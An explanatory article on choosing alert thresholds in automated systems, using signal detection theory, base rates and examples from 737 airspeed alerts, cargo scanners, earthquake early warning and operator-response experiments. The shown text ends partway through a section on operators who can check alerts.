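# Setting alert thresholds in automated systems: predictability, operator skill and false alarms

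## What is an alert threshold, and why is it hard to set?

An alert threshold is the strength of evidence at which an automated system calls for a person's attention. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors, aircraft instruments and trading screens all measure some quantity and issue an alert when it passes a set value. The alert can be anything from a caution light to a request for approval. Lowering the threshold produces more alerts. Alert thresholds are a topic in human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the mathematics comes from signal detection theory, a model of how to decide whether a noisy measurement contains a real event.

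### Two airspeed readings that disagree

A Boeing 737-800 has two main airspeed systems, one on each side of the aircraft, which supply the pilots' displays on their respective sides. A third, independent system feeds a standby instrument. If the left and right speeds differ by more than 5 knots for at least 5 seconds, the amber message IAS DISAGREE (for "indicated airspeed") appears on both displays, without a sound. Similar messages appear if the altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for 5 seconds, or if the angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. BEA's *Incidents to the Boeing 737* (2020), a report by the French air accident investigators on a Transavia France aircraft, gives these figures. On 7 February 2018 the airspeed message appeared at roughly the moment the captain raised the nose for take-off from Norwich. The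 crew saw that the left display and the standby instrument agreed, concluded that the right side was wrong, and flew on to Paris.

The designers of that message had to choose how large a disagreement between the sensors would trigger it and how long the disagreement had to last. Two healthy sensors on opposite sides of an aircraft rarely give the same reading, and a gust can briefly widen the difference. With a limit of 2 knots and no waiting time, the message would probably appear on many flights with nothing wrong, often during the take-off run, when pilots are busy. A crew might also respond by abandoning the take-off at high speed, which is dangerous. With a limit of 20 knots for 30 seconds, the message would almost never appear on healthy aircraft, but a crew with a faulty sensor could be in the air before learning of it.

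The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11O0031* shows what can happen when a crew learns of a fault late. On a 737 leaving Toronto in 2011, a failure on the right side led to wrong speed readings, erroneous stall warnings and, for reasons the Board could not establish, a display command to lower the nose soon after lift-off. The captain could see outside and ignored the command. During the takeoff roll, about 15 seconds had passed between the captain's routine call at 80 knots and V1, the highest speed at which a crew can still begin to abort the takeoff. A 5-second wait before an alert would take up a third of that time. The first officer noticed the airspeed alert only as the automated V1 call sounded.

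Thresholds can also miss faults that develop slowly. The BEA traced the Transavia problem to the right angle-of-attack sensor, whose readings also feed the airspeed calculation. It found signs of the defect in flight data from March 2015, a few weeks after the aircraft was delivered, but the alerts came almost three years later. The investigators thought the difference between the two sensors' readings had probably been too small until then to trigger the message.

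### The four outcomes

Any threshold produces four kinds of outcome. A hit is an alert when the event is present, and a miss is an event that occurs without an alert. A false alarm is an alert when the event is absent. A correct silence is the absence of both. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, illustrates them with invented figures for a machine that scans air cargo for explosives:

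| | Explosives present | No explosives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | 500 false alarms | 590 |
| No alert | 10 misses | 9,500 correct silences | 9,510 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases checked, here 100 in 10,100, or about 1%. The predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, here 90 of 590, or about 15%. Cazares notes that the developer can report that the machine catches 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on only 5% of harmless items, while the person who opens the flagged boxes finds nothing in about 85 of every 100. Both descriptions are accurate because the base rate is so low that 5% of the harmless items outnumber all the threats. If only 10 items held explosives, the same machine would give 9 hits and about 500 false alarms, and the predictive value would fall below 2%.

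Operators have to judge silence as well as alerts. Acting on an alert is called compliance, and trusting silence to mean that all is well is called reliance. With this scanner, reliance is almost always justified, because 9,500 of 9,510 silences are correct. Compliance usually leads to a search that finds nothing, but the search is still worth making when the threat is explosives.

Cargo can be counted item by item, but an airspeed monitor runs continuously, so there is no natural way to count the times it was correctly silent during a flight. Cazares notes that testers of such systems often count false alarms per unit of time or distance instead.

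### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Signal detection theory explains why misses and false alarms trade off against each other. The trade-off can be drawn as two bell-shaped curves along a scale of measured disagreement between two sensors. One curve shows the spread of disagreement when both sensors work, and the other shows it when one has failed. The second curve sits further to the right, but the two overlap because a healthy pair sometimes differs a lot and a failed pair sometimes differs little. The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and any disagreement to the right of it triggers an alert. Moving the line left reduces misses but increases false alarms, and moving it right does the opposite. While the curves overlap, no threshold can eliminate both errors.

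Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's spread. (In medicine, sensitivity means the share of real cases that a test detects.) The criterion (beta) expresses the position of the line as a likelihood ratio. If a disagreement of 5 knots were twenty times as likely with a failed sensor as with healthy ones, a threshold at 5 knots would have a criterion of 20. Using a likelihood ratio puts thresholds in knots, dollars and heartbeats on a common scale. A short formula gives the best criterion from the base rate and the value of each outcome.

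Anyone with access to the settings can move a threshold. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that sensitivity, the system's ability to tell real problems from harmless events, usually depends on the technology, and users can do little to change it. Their examples include a cook who wants a higher threshold on the smoke alarm while making a stir-fry, and a factory that wants a lower threshold for detecting product damage after it has shipped faulty goods. Both have good reasons, but the cook's new setting does not make the alarm better at telling a house fire from a hot pan.

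A detector needs more or better evidence to reduce both false alarms and misses. The 5-second wait on the 737 provides some, because a gust passes and a fault tends to last, but it delays the alert. A second instrument can provide more. In Cazares's example, a more complex and expensive scanner re-examines the 590 items that set off the first one. This cuts false alarms from 500 to 20 and raises the predictive value from 15% to 81%, but it misses 2 more explosives. If the two bell curves have the same spread, raising the first scanner's threshold until it alone gave only 20 false alarms would let through about 48 of the 100 explosives, compared with 12 for the pair. Because the second scanner removes most false alarms, there is also room to lower the first one's threshold and catch some of the missed explosives.

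### False alarms and nuisance alerts

A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rule but of no use to the operator. If pilots deliberately land with an unusual flap setting, an alert about the flaps is a nuisance because it correctly reports a setting they chose. A different threshold would not help much, because the measurement is already accurate but the system lacks context. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends an inhibit for this case, which lets the crew suppress the alert in advance.

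In FAA guidance, "false alert" means only an alert caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. The term "false alarm" in signal detection theory is broader and also includes alerts from working equipment when an ordinary reading crosses the threshold by chance.

Whether an alert was a nuisance depends on what the operator needed at the time, which we can't tell from a log of alerts alone. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, therefore estimated the share of unnecessary alerts in air traffic control from how long the alerts lasted, how often controllers responded to them, and when they responded.

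False alerts and nuisance alerts need different fixes but do similar harm. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to a crew's workload and lower its confidence in the system, so that it may ignore a real alert. After many false alerts, operators may respond to true ones more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Even an operator who trusts the system completely can properly examine only a limited number of alerts in a given time, a number called the alert budget.

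### Informing, asking for approval, handing over

The burden of a false alarm also depends on what the alert requires of the person. Many alerts only inform. The US rule for airliners, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts these by urgency. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps a later response. A mistaken advisory may require no more than a glance from the crew.

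A request for approval is more disruptive, because the action waits until somebody answers. Such requests are common with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes users who act as "approvers" from those who act as "observers". The agent involves an approver when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off switch. The framework leaves open how to keep approvers from drifting into meaningless approvals. Alerts can also be soft warnings, which the operator can dismiss, or hard blocks, which stop the action.

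Handing over control demands the most of an operator, so a threshold that suits an amber message may be much too low for a handover. On the Toronto flight, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, disconnected at about 90 knots and a caution light came on, so the captain had to check the thrust during the take-off run. Bainbridge (1983) argued that a person who must take over from automation needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, because a takeover tends to come when something is wrong with the process and unusual actions are necessary.

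### Predictability, skill and the rule of thumb

Predictability is how closely one can forecast the normal behaviour of the monitored quantity, and how stable that forecast is. It might matter because a predictable process has normal readings within a narrow range, so a small departure stands out and a low threshold causes few false alarms. When normal readings vary widely, a departure of the same size is weak evidence of a problem, and when they shift over time, a threshold that worked last month may fail today. Some of the variation can come from missing information. In children's intensive care, for example, the normal heart rate depends on age, and Botzer and colleagues observe that using the same thresholds for all patients may cause excessive alarms for some of them.

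Operator skill is the ability to tell true alerts from false ones and to act well on the true ones. It might matter because a skilled operator loses little time on a false alarm and gains more from a true one, as the Norwich crew did by checking the standby instrument. Hours of experience are only a rough guide to this skill. The same fault returned the next morning with a different crew, whose captain had more than 10,000 hours on the 737 but had never faced a failure between 80 knots and V1.

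A common rule of thumb is that a system should alert the operator readily where the environment is predictable and the operator is skilled, and sparingly otherwise. An example of the first situation is aircraft sensor checks, in which computers compare readings from duplicate instruments. The expected difference is close to zero on every flight, and the alert goes to trained pilots who have a checklist for it.

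Its example of the second is trading. In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Dhar (2016) placed long-term investing close to a coin toss in predictability and short-term trading only slightly above it. Traders often set their screens to turn a holding red when its price drops by a chosen amount. When the whole market falls, half the screen turns red, which Henri Waelbroeck of the trading-software company Portware told Markets Media (2016) is "not that useful".

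Under this rule, the threshold should be low when the process is predictable and the operator is skilled. It should be highest when the process is unpredictable and the operator is unskilled, as with a novice investor using a price-alert app. If the process is predictable but the operator is unskilled, the threshold should be higher than a skilled operator would need, so that only clear cases trigger an alert. It should also be high if the process is unpredictable but the operator is skilled, as with a professional trader, because skill does not make the market easier to forecast. The rule does not determine which of these last two thresholds should be higher.

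## How does predictability change where the threshold should sit?

### The best criterion for a machine judged alone

Suppose a machine takes one reading and must either alert or stay silent. Correct outcomes cost nothing, a false alarm has one cost and a miss has another. If the reading puts the probability of the event at q, an alert is wasted with probability 1 − q and silence is a mistake with probability q. The expected cost of an alert is therefore (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of silence is q times the cost of a miss. The alert is cheaper when

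q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and to 0.1% if a miss is 999 times as bad.

The rule can also be written as a criterion, the likelihood ratio at which the machine should start to alert. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of an event after a reading as the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the reading. With a base rate of p, the odds before the reading are p / (1 − p). Setting the odds after the reading equal to the break-even odds and solving for the likelihood ratio gives the best criterion, β*:

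β* = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a more general version that also assigns values to correct outcomes. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 999 / 100, or about 10. The machine should then alert when a reading is at least ten times as likely with the event as without it.

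This formula contains only the base rate and the costs, but predictability determines how large a deviation must be before it is ten times as likely with the event as without it, and how often deviations that large will occur. The formula also omits the operator, although a person who checks each alert before acting can greatly reduce the cost of false alarms.

Developers sometimes tune a detector without considering how harmful each kind of error is. Botzer and colleagues describe a rule that maximises the share of correct decisions, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this rule sets the criterion at 999. A weak detector would then almost never alert, yet would still be right 99.9% of the time. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) describes how, as events get rarer, accuracy and many other common scores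 push the best threshold towards its upper limit, however strong the signal is.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Collision warnings for cars have the same problem as the cargo scanner. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even a good detector would give mostly false alarms.

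By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an alert is true are the odds of the event before the reading, multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false alarm rate. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 approaches to another car would end in a collision, and that a warning system catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. Even though the hit rate is 990 times the false alarm rate, only about 1% of the alerts are true. For half of them to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

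The base rate also depends on how often the machine checks. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of fault and attack detection in industrial plants, considers a detector that checks every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false alarm rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, and 1% gives about 29. If the plant had one real fault a month, lasting for a single check, the base rate would be 1 in 86,400, and even the lower rate would produce about 86 false alarms for each fault. A detector that checked every hour would raise far fewer false alarms at the same rate, but might find the fault up to an hour late.

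A threshold may be high enough even if its alerts have a low predictive value. The break-even probability applies to the weakest reading that sets off an alert, while the predictive value is an average over all alerts, including the obvious ones. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth giving at a probability of 0.1%, so a threshold at which 1% of alerts are true could be too high. This calculation assumes that people keep responding to alerts that are nearly always false, but Parasuraman and colleagues noted that drivers dislike false warnings.

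### Predictability as sensitivity

Sensitivity, d′, connects predictability to these calculations. For a monitored quantity with a forecast,

d′ = shift caused by the event / standard deviation of normal variation

Normal variation here means the variation that the forecast doesn't explain. For example, a heart rate forecast that accounts for a child's age leaves less variation unexplained, which raises d′.

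Suppose a fault moves a reading by 10 units. d′ is 5 if normal readings have a standard deviation of 2 units, and 1 if the standard deviation is 10 units. These values assume the simplest version of signal detection theory, in which readings follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation whether or not there is a fault.

d′ can also be calculated from a detector's record by converting its hit rate and false alarm rate into standard deviations and subtracting the second from the first. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people in a memory test, one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms and the other with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Both have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in where they set their criterion. By the same method, the cargo scanner with 90% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.9.

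To see how much d′ matters, suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The two ratios cancel and β* is 1, so the machine should alert whenever a reading is more likely with the event than without it. The threshold is then halfway between the two averages, at 5 units, for both the predictable and the unpredictable process.

| | Predictable (d′ = 5) | Unpredictable (d′ = 1) |
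|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5 units | 5 units |
| Share of events caught | 99.4% | 69% |
| Alerts per 1,000 checks | 7 | 309 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 0.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 checks, in false alarms | 12 | 616 |

The best threshold is the same for both processes, but the unpredictable one produces more than 40 times as many alerts. With these losses, its detector is still worth having. A machine that never alerted would miss one event per 1,000 checks on average, for a loss of 999, and the weak detector avoids more than a third of that.

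The saving depends on somebody examining 309 alerts. Suppose the operator can examine only 10 alerts per 1,000 checks. The detector with a d′ of 5 already stays within that limit. The detector with a d′ of 1 does so only if its threshold rises from 5 units to about 23. It then catches only about 9% of events, and more than 99% of its alerts are still false. The cost per 1,000 checks rises to about 917, which is not much better than having no detector.

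Raising the threshold to fit the budget has the same effect as assuming that a miss is less serious relative to a false alarm. A threshold of 23 units corresponds to a criterion of about 6, which would be the best choice if a miss were 160 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the organisation may do better to pay for more operators or a better forecast. A budget also gives a fair way to compare detectors. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* fixes a false alarm rate before any results are seen and reports the share of attacks and faults that each detector catches at that rate. The usual score averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no plant could use.

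### When noise raises the threshold and when it lowers it

In the example above, noise left the best threshold where it was because the criterion happened to be 1. For other criteria the threshold moves. Let normal readings average 0 with standard deviation σ, and let the event raise the average by S. For two normal distributions of equal width, the likelihood ratio of a reading x is

exp[S × (x − S/2) / σ²]

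At the midpoint, where x is S/2, the ratio is 1. Each further unit multiplies it by a constant factor. With S = 10 and σ = 2, the factor is about 12, so a reading less than one unit past the midpoint is already ten times as likely under the event. With σ = 10, each unit adds only about 10%, and it takes 23 units to reach the same strength of evidence. Setting the ratio equal to β and solving for x gives the deviation at which the machine should alert:

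x = S/2 + (σ²/S) × ln β

Meyer and Kuchar give an equivalent formula, ln β = c × d′, where c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint in standard deviations. The table shows the best threshold when the shift is 10 units and the base rate is 1 in 1,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Threshold at σ = 2 | Threshold at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 28 |
| 999 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
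| About 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.1 | −18 |

In the top row, noise raises the threshold from 5.9 to 28, as the rule of thumb predicts. The noisy detector catches only about 4% of events, compared with 98% for the quiet one. This is the best it can do at those costs, because most of the readings it could alert on would not be worth a person's time.

In the bottom row, noise lowers the threshold to −18, well below the average normal reading. The break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000, and the base rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times higher, so the machine should alert unless a reading cuts the odds tenfold. A precise instrument often gives such a reading but a noisy one rarely does, so the noisy machine would alert on about 96% of normal checks. It would be simpler to take the precaution every time, as people do with seat belts.

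Noise therefore raises the best threshold only when β is greater than 1, and lowers it when β is less than 1. For an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, β equals 1 when a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule of thumb leaves out this condition. It works for rare events when errors do moderate harm, but it can be badly wrong when a miss is a disaster and an alert takes up a few seconds.

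Expressing thresholds in standard deviations can hide the difference between a good detector and a poor one. In the top row of the table, the best threshold is 3.0 standard deviations for the quiet process and 2.8 for the noisy one. An engineer who set both thresholds at 3 would be close to the best setting for both processes, and might not notice that one detector finds nearly every fault while the other finds almost none.

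### Earthquake warnings

In earthquake early warning, forecasts are noisy and missed alerts can be harmful. These systems detect an earthquake as it begins, estimate its size and location, and warn people farther away before the shaking reaches them. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) asked how well such a system could do if it knew the size and location exactly from the start. Even then, the shaking at a given place typically differs from the forecast by a factor of about two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes across California for a user who suffers damage when the ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity.

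| Probability of damaging shaking needed for an alert | Forecast shaking at that point (% of gravity) | Damaging earthquakes caught | False alerts, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6 | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 20 | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 73% | 70% |

The middle row shows the setting most people would probably choose, which sends an alert whenever the forecast reaches the level that causes damage. It misses 72% of the damaging earthquakes. The cause is again a base rate, since there are roughly ten times as many earthquakes for each step down in magnitude. Only a tiny fraction of the small ones shake a given place much harder than expected, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the damaging shaking.

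How low the threshold should go depends on the cost of responding. In this model, even a correct alert has a cost because the user has to act on it, so the break-even probability is the cost of acting divided by the cost of the damage prevented. Minson and colleagues imagine a print shop whose presses would jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. Stopping the presses safely would cost $200 in lost work, so the shop should stop them when the probability of damaging shaking is above 20%.

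For a user whose damage would cost 100 times as much as the response, alerting at a probability of 50% saves only 28% of the preventable loss. Alerting at 5% saves 80%, even though 79% of the alerts are false. The break-even probability for this user is 1%, so an even lower threshold would save more. Taking cover under a desk is this kind of response, but an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million each time, and the researchers doubt that early warning would be a good tool for reactors. An office worker and a reactor operator should therefore have very different thresholds, even though ground shaking is equally unpredictable for both.

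### Heavy tails

The calculations with d′ assume a normal distribution, in which extreme readings are very rare. Many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. A threshold set from the standard deviation alone can therefore produce far more false alarms than its designer expected.

Suppose a monitor alerts when a reading is more than 4 standard deviations from its average in either direction. If normal readings follow a normal distribution, a false alarm occurs about once in 15,800 checks. If they have the same standard deviation but follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard example of heavy tails, a false alarm occurs about once in 162 checks. With one check per trading day, false alarms would occur about once every 63 years in the first case and once every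 eight months in the second. Bringing the second rate back to 1 in 15,800 would require a threshold of almost 19 standard deviations, and the monitor would then miss most of the events it was built to find.

Heavy tails also make the most extreme readings weaker evidence of the event. Under a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio keeps growing as the reading gets larger. With heavy tails, it rises, peaks and then falls back towards 1. For the fault that shifts readings by 10 units, with a standard deviation of 2 and the same t distribution, a reading of 10 is 676 times as likely with the fault as without it, but a reading of 28 is only about 6 times as likely. Neither a fault of the expected size nor ordinary variation explains a reading of 28 well. It may come from a third cause, such as a broken sensor or an event that nobody modelled, so a person may need to look at it.

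The ratio in this example never rises above about 730. If the base rate were 1 in 1,000 and the two errors were equally bad, the criterion would be 999, and no single reading could justify an alert. An alert would require a second measurement or several readings in a row.

### Drifting baselines

A process that is easy to forecast this month can still cause trouble if its normal behaviour changes. In the predictable process above, with a standard deviation of 2 units and a threshold of 5 units, false alarms rise from about 6 per 1,000 checks to 67 if the average normal reading drifts up by 2 units. If it drifts down by 2 units, false alarms almost disappear, but the share of missed events rises from 0.6% to 6.7%. An operator would probably notice the upward drift within days. The downward drift is more dangerous because its only sign is a drop in alarms, which looks like an improvement.

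The spread can change as well as the average. If the standard deviation doubled to 4 units while the threshold stayed at 5, the system would give false alarms on about 11% of normal checks and miss about 11% of events.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) presents an early warning system for securities. The researchers chose thresholds on one set of data to give 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per security per year, then applied them unchanged to new data. The false alert rate was not guaranteed to match the target there, because the distribution of scores had drifted. A threshold set on past data therefore gives only an estimate of the future false alert rate.

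One remedy is to compare each reading with a recent average instead of a fixed one, so that the threshold follows the drift. But a slow fault can shift the average too, and so go undetected. A monitor that kept updating its baseline from recent flights might never have detected the slow defect in the Transavia aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor.

### Early warning against certainty

Many alerts concern something that has not happened yet, so the designer has to choose how far ahead to look as well as where to set the threshold. In *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hansman separates internal threats, such as low oil pressure or an engine fire, from external ones, such as traffic, terrain and weather. An aircraft's own systems are normally well defined and their logic changes little, whereas the outside world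 is less well defined, has random elements, and may develop differently depending on what the operator does.

Forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. One of Hansman's slides shows an aircraft's position projected up to 20 minutes ahead, with an uncertainty of 15 knots in its speed along the track. The resulting uncertainty in position is half a nautical mile after 2 minutes and 5 nautical miles after 20. If this were the only source of error, a collision alert would be ten times less sensitive at 20 minutes than at 2.

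Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an MIT thesis on forward collision warnings in cars, calculates how early an alert must come for drivers with different reaction times. A car travelling at 60 mph that brakes hard, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, takes 3.4 seconds to stop. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 284 feet to stop, and every further second of reaction adds 88 feet. Measured as time to collision at the current speed, the alert has to come 3.2 seconds ahead for this driver, 4.8 seconds ahead for one who takes 3 seconds to react, and more than 7 seconds ahead for a distracted driver who takes 6 seconds.

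A warning 7 seconds ahead will often be unnecessary, because most situations on a road resolve themselves in that time. Jones gives the example of a car in a bend that points briefly at an object beside the road. A simple system issues an alert because the car would hit the object if it kept going straight, but the driver is already turning and will miss it. A better radar would not prevent this alert, because the measured position and speed are already correct and the uncertainty is about what the driver and the other vehicles will do next.

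Jones describes the choice of when to alert with a curve called the system operating characteristic. For each possible alert time, it plots the probability that the driver avoids the collision against the probability that the alert was unnecessary. Very early alerts are nearly always followed by a safe outcome but are nearly always unnecessary, while very late ones are nearly always justified but often fail to prevent the collision. The curve depends on the driver's reaction and the car's brakes as well as the sensor, so faster braking or a more attentive driver improves it even with the same radar.

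Waiting usually makes a forecast more certain, but it leaves less time to act on an alert. This is a reason to lower the threshold that is separate from the quality of the evidence. If a driver needs 3 seconds to respond and the system becomes certain only 2 seconds before a collision, the threshold has to be low enough to trigger an alert while the system is still unsure.

Using two thresholds can ease the problem. Jones proposed a mild early alert at a low threshold, followed by a serious late alert if the danger grows. The early alert does little harm when it is wrong, so its break-even probability is lower, and it prepares the driver to react faster to the late one. Jones tested the idea in a driving simulator, with staged hazards that would end in a collision if the driver did nothing. Drivers whose early alerts also showed the hazard's location avoided more of the dangerous situations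 than drivers who had only the late alert, and they tended to respond earlier and more consistently. The simulator contained many more hazards per hour than a real road, so the experiment provides little evidence of how drivers would treat the early alerts after months of ordinary driving.

### Dhar's map of predictability and cost

The rule of thumb is based on predictability and skill but not the cost of errors. Dhar's *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* puts predictability and cost on the same chart, but for the different purpose of deciding whether a machine or a person should make a decision. Predictability here means how much better than chance the best current systems perform. Credit card fraud detection and spam filtering are more predictable than trading but still produce many errors of both kinds. Driverless cars are near the predictable end, because the physics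 of driving is well understood.

The second axis is the cost per error. Dhar draws an upward-sloping line across the chart, the "automation frontier". The more costly a decision's errors, the more predictable it has to be before a machine should take it over. In 2016, high-frequency trading and online advertising fell below the line, and machines already made most of those decisions. Predicting diabetes fell above it, so doctors remained involved. Decisions can cross the line when better data makes them more predictable or heavier regulation raises the cost of their errors.

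For a given cost of error, the map implies that a machine should involve a person more when a process is less predictable, which is the opposite of the rule of thumb. The two are compatible because they concern different kinds of alert. If a machine needs approval to act, an unpredictable case is a good reason to ask. If the alert only warns a person that something may be wrong, an unpredictable process makes the warning less informative. High-frequency trading gets few calls to a person under both approaches. Under the rule of thumb, this is because the market is unpredictable, while for Dhar it is because each error costs little.

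The map is too coarse for setting an alert threshold. It has a single cost per error, while β* depends on the ratio between the costs of misses and false alarms. Dhar's examples show why the ratio matters. Designers of spam filters let some spam through to avoid blocking legitimate mail. A missed case of diabetes can lead to the loss of a limb, while a false positive may lead to unnecessary tests or medication. The map also has no base rate, and it gives each field one position, although a single fraud system handles both obvious and doubtful cases. The positions come from Dhar and collaborators' experience building prediction systems, and the article gives no measurements for them.

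Dhar suggests that the biggest challenge may be "edge cases", situations that are new to the machine. A predictability score describes average performance on familiar cases, so even a field at the predictable end of the map can contain situations where the machine's forecast is worthless. The formula for β* has the same weakness because it needs a likelihood ratio, which nobody can estimate for a kind of event that has never occurred. A designer can add a separate alert for readings unlike any in the machine's past data, with a threshold based on how unfamiliar the reading is.

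## How do people respond when many alerts are false?

### Compliance and reliance

The alert threshold that works best for the machine alone can be a poor choice if the operator stops responding to its alerts. Most of the evidence on how operators respond comes from laboratory experiments in which students handle alerts while doing another task. Studies of real alert records from air traffic control have found rather different results.

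Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In the paper's experiment, people partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display people had to judge.

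Meyer later worked out how a rational operator would behave. According to *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), compliance should depend only on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance only on the share of silences that are correct. Moving the threshold raises one share and lowers the other. Suppose a detector has a d′ of 2 and makes 1,000 checks, 100 of which contain an event.

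| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50 | 84 |
| Misses | 50 | 16 |
| False alarms | 20 | 143 |
| Correct silences | 880 | 757 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 71% | 37% |
| Share of silences that are correct | 95% | 98% |

With the low threshold, the operator has less reason to act on an alert and more reason to trust that all is well when there is none. An operator who trusts the silence can concentrate on another task until an alert comes, instead of continually checking the instruments. However, the operator has to deal with 227 alerts instead of 70.

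### When people cannot check an alert

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two early experiments on predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), people mostly responded quickly when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but clearly slowed down when only 25% were. In the experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995), 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Only about 10% of participants responded to all the alarms or to none.

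Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with 256 participants in total, in a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute went through a quality check, and an alarm system showed a red or green light for each one. Participants decided whether to send each container back for rework or let it through, while also calculating and placing orders for chemicals. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and gave false alarms on 40% of good ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. These rates were the same for all five groups, but the share of faulty containers differed, which greatly changed how often an alarm was correct.

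| Containers that were faulty | Red lights that were true | Green lights that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

The 56 participants in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was true, but they had practised with the system and knew how often it was wrong. By the second half, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them, while the groups whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all.

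The people who ignored nearly all the alarms had a good reason. Participants lost 2 points for either a miss or a false alarm, so an alarm was worth acting on only if it was more than 50% likely to be true. Responding to only some of the alarms was a worse strategy, because participants could not tell which were true. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. The people in that group who used a mixed strategy responded to 47% of alarms on average, which would make them right only about 51% of the time. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the other task, and the three groups with the least reliable alarms placed more orders.

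Ignoring some alarms because many are false, known as the cry-wolf effect, can therefore be a sensible use of time. But it is dangerous when misses are so much worse than false alarms that even an alarm with a 10% chance of being true is worth acting on. Manzey and colleagues recommend that such workplaces clearly order operators to respond to every alarm, rather than leave the decision to them. They would automate the response where more than half the alarms are true and nobody can check them, because people comply with nearly all of these alarms anyway.

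People may ignore an alarm without distrusting the system. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed what appears to be the same group of 56 people. Response rates correlated at 0.65 with participants' own estimates of how many alarms were true, and adding trust ratings did not improve the prediction of response rates. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true and higher when only 10% were, perhaps because participants could then predict that an alarm would be false. Asking operators whether they trust an alarm may therefore reveal little about whether they will respond to it.

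### When people can check

Most operators can check an alert, as the Norwich crew could with the standby instrument. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 new participants could open a display that showed with certainty whether a container was faulty. Each check took about 8 seconds, during which they could not work on the orders.

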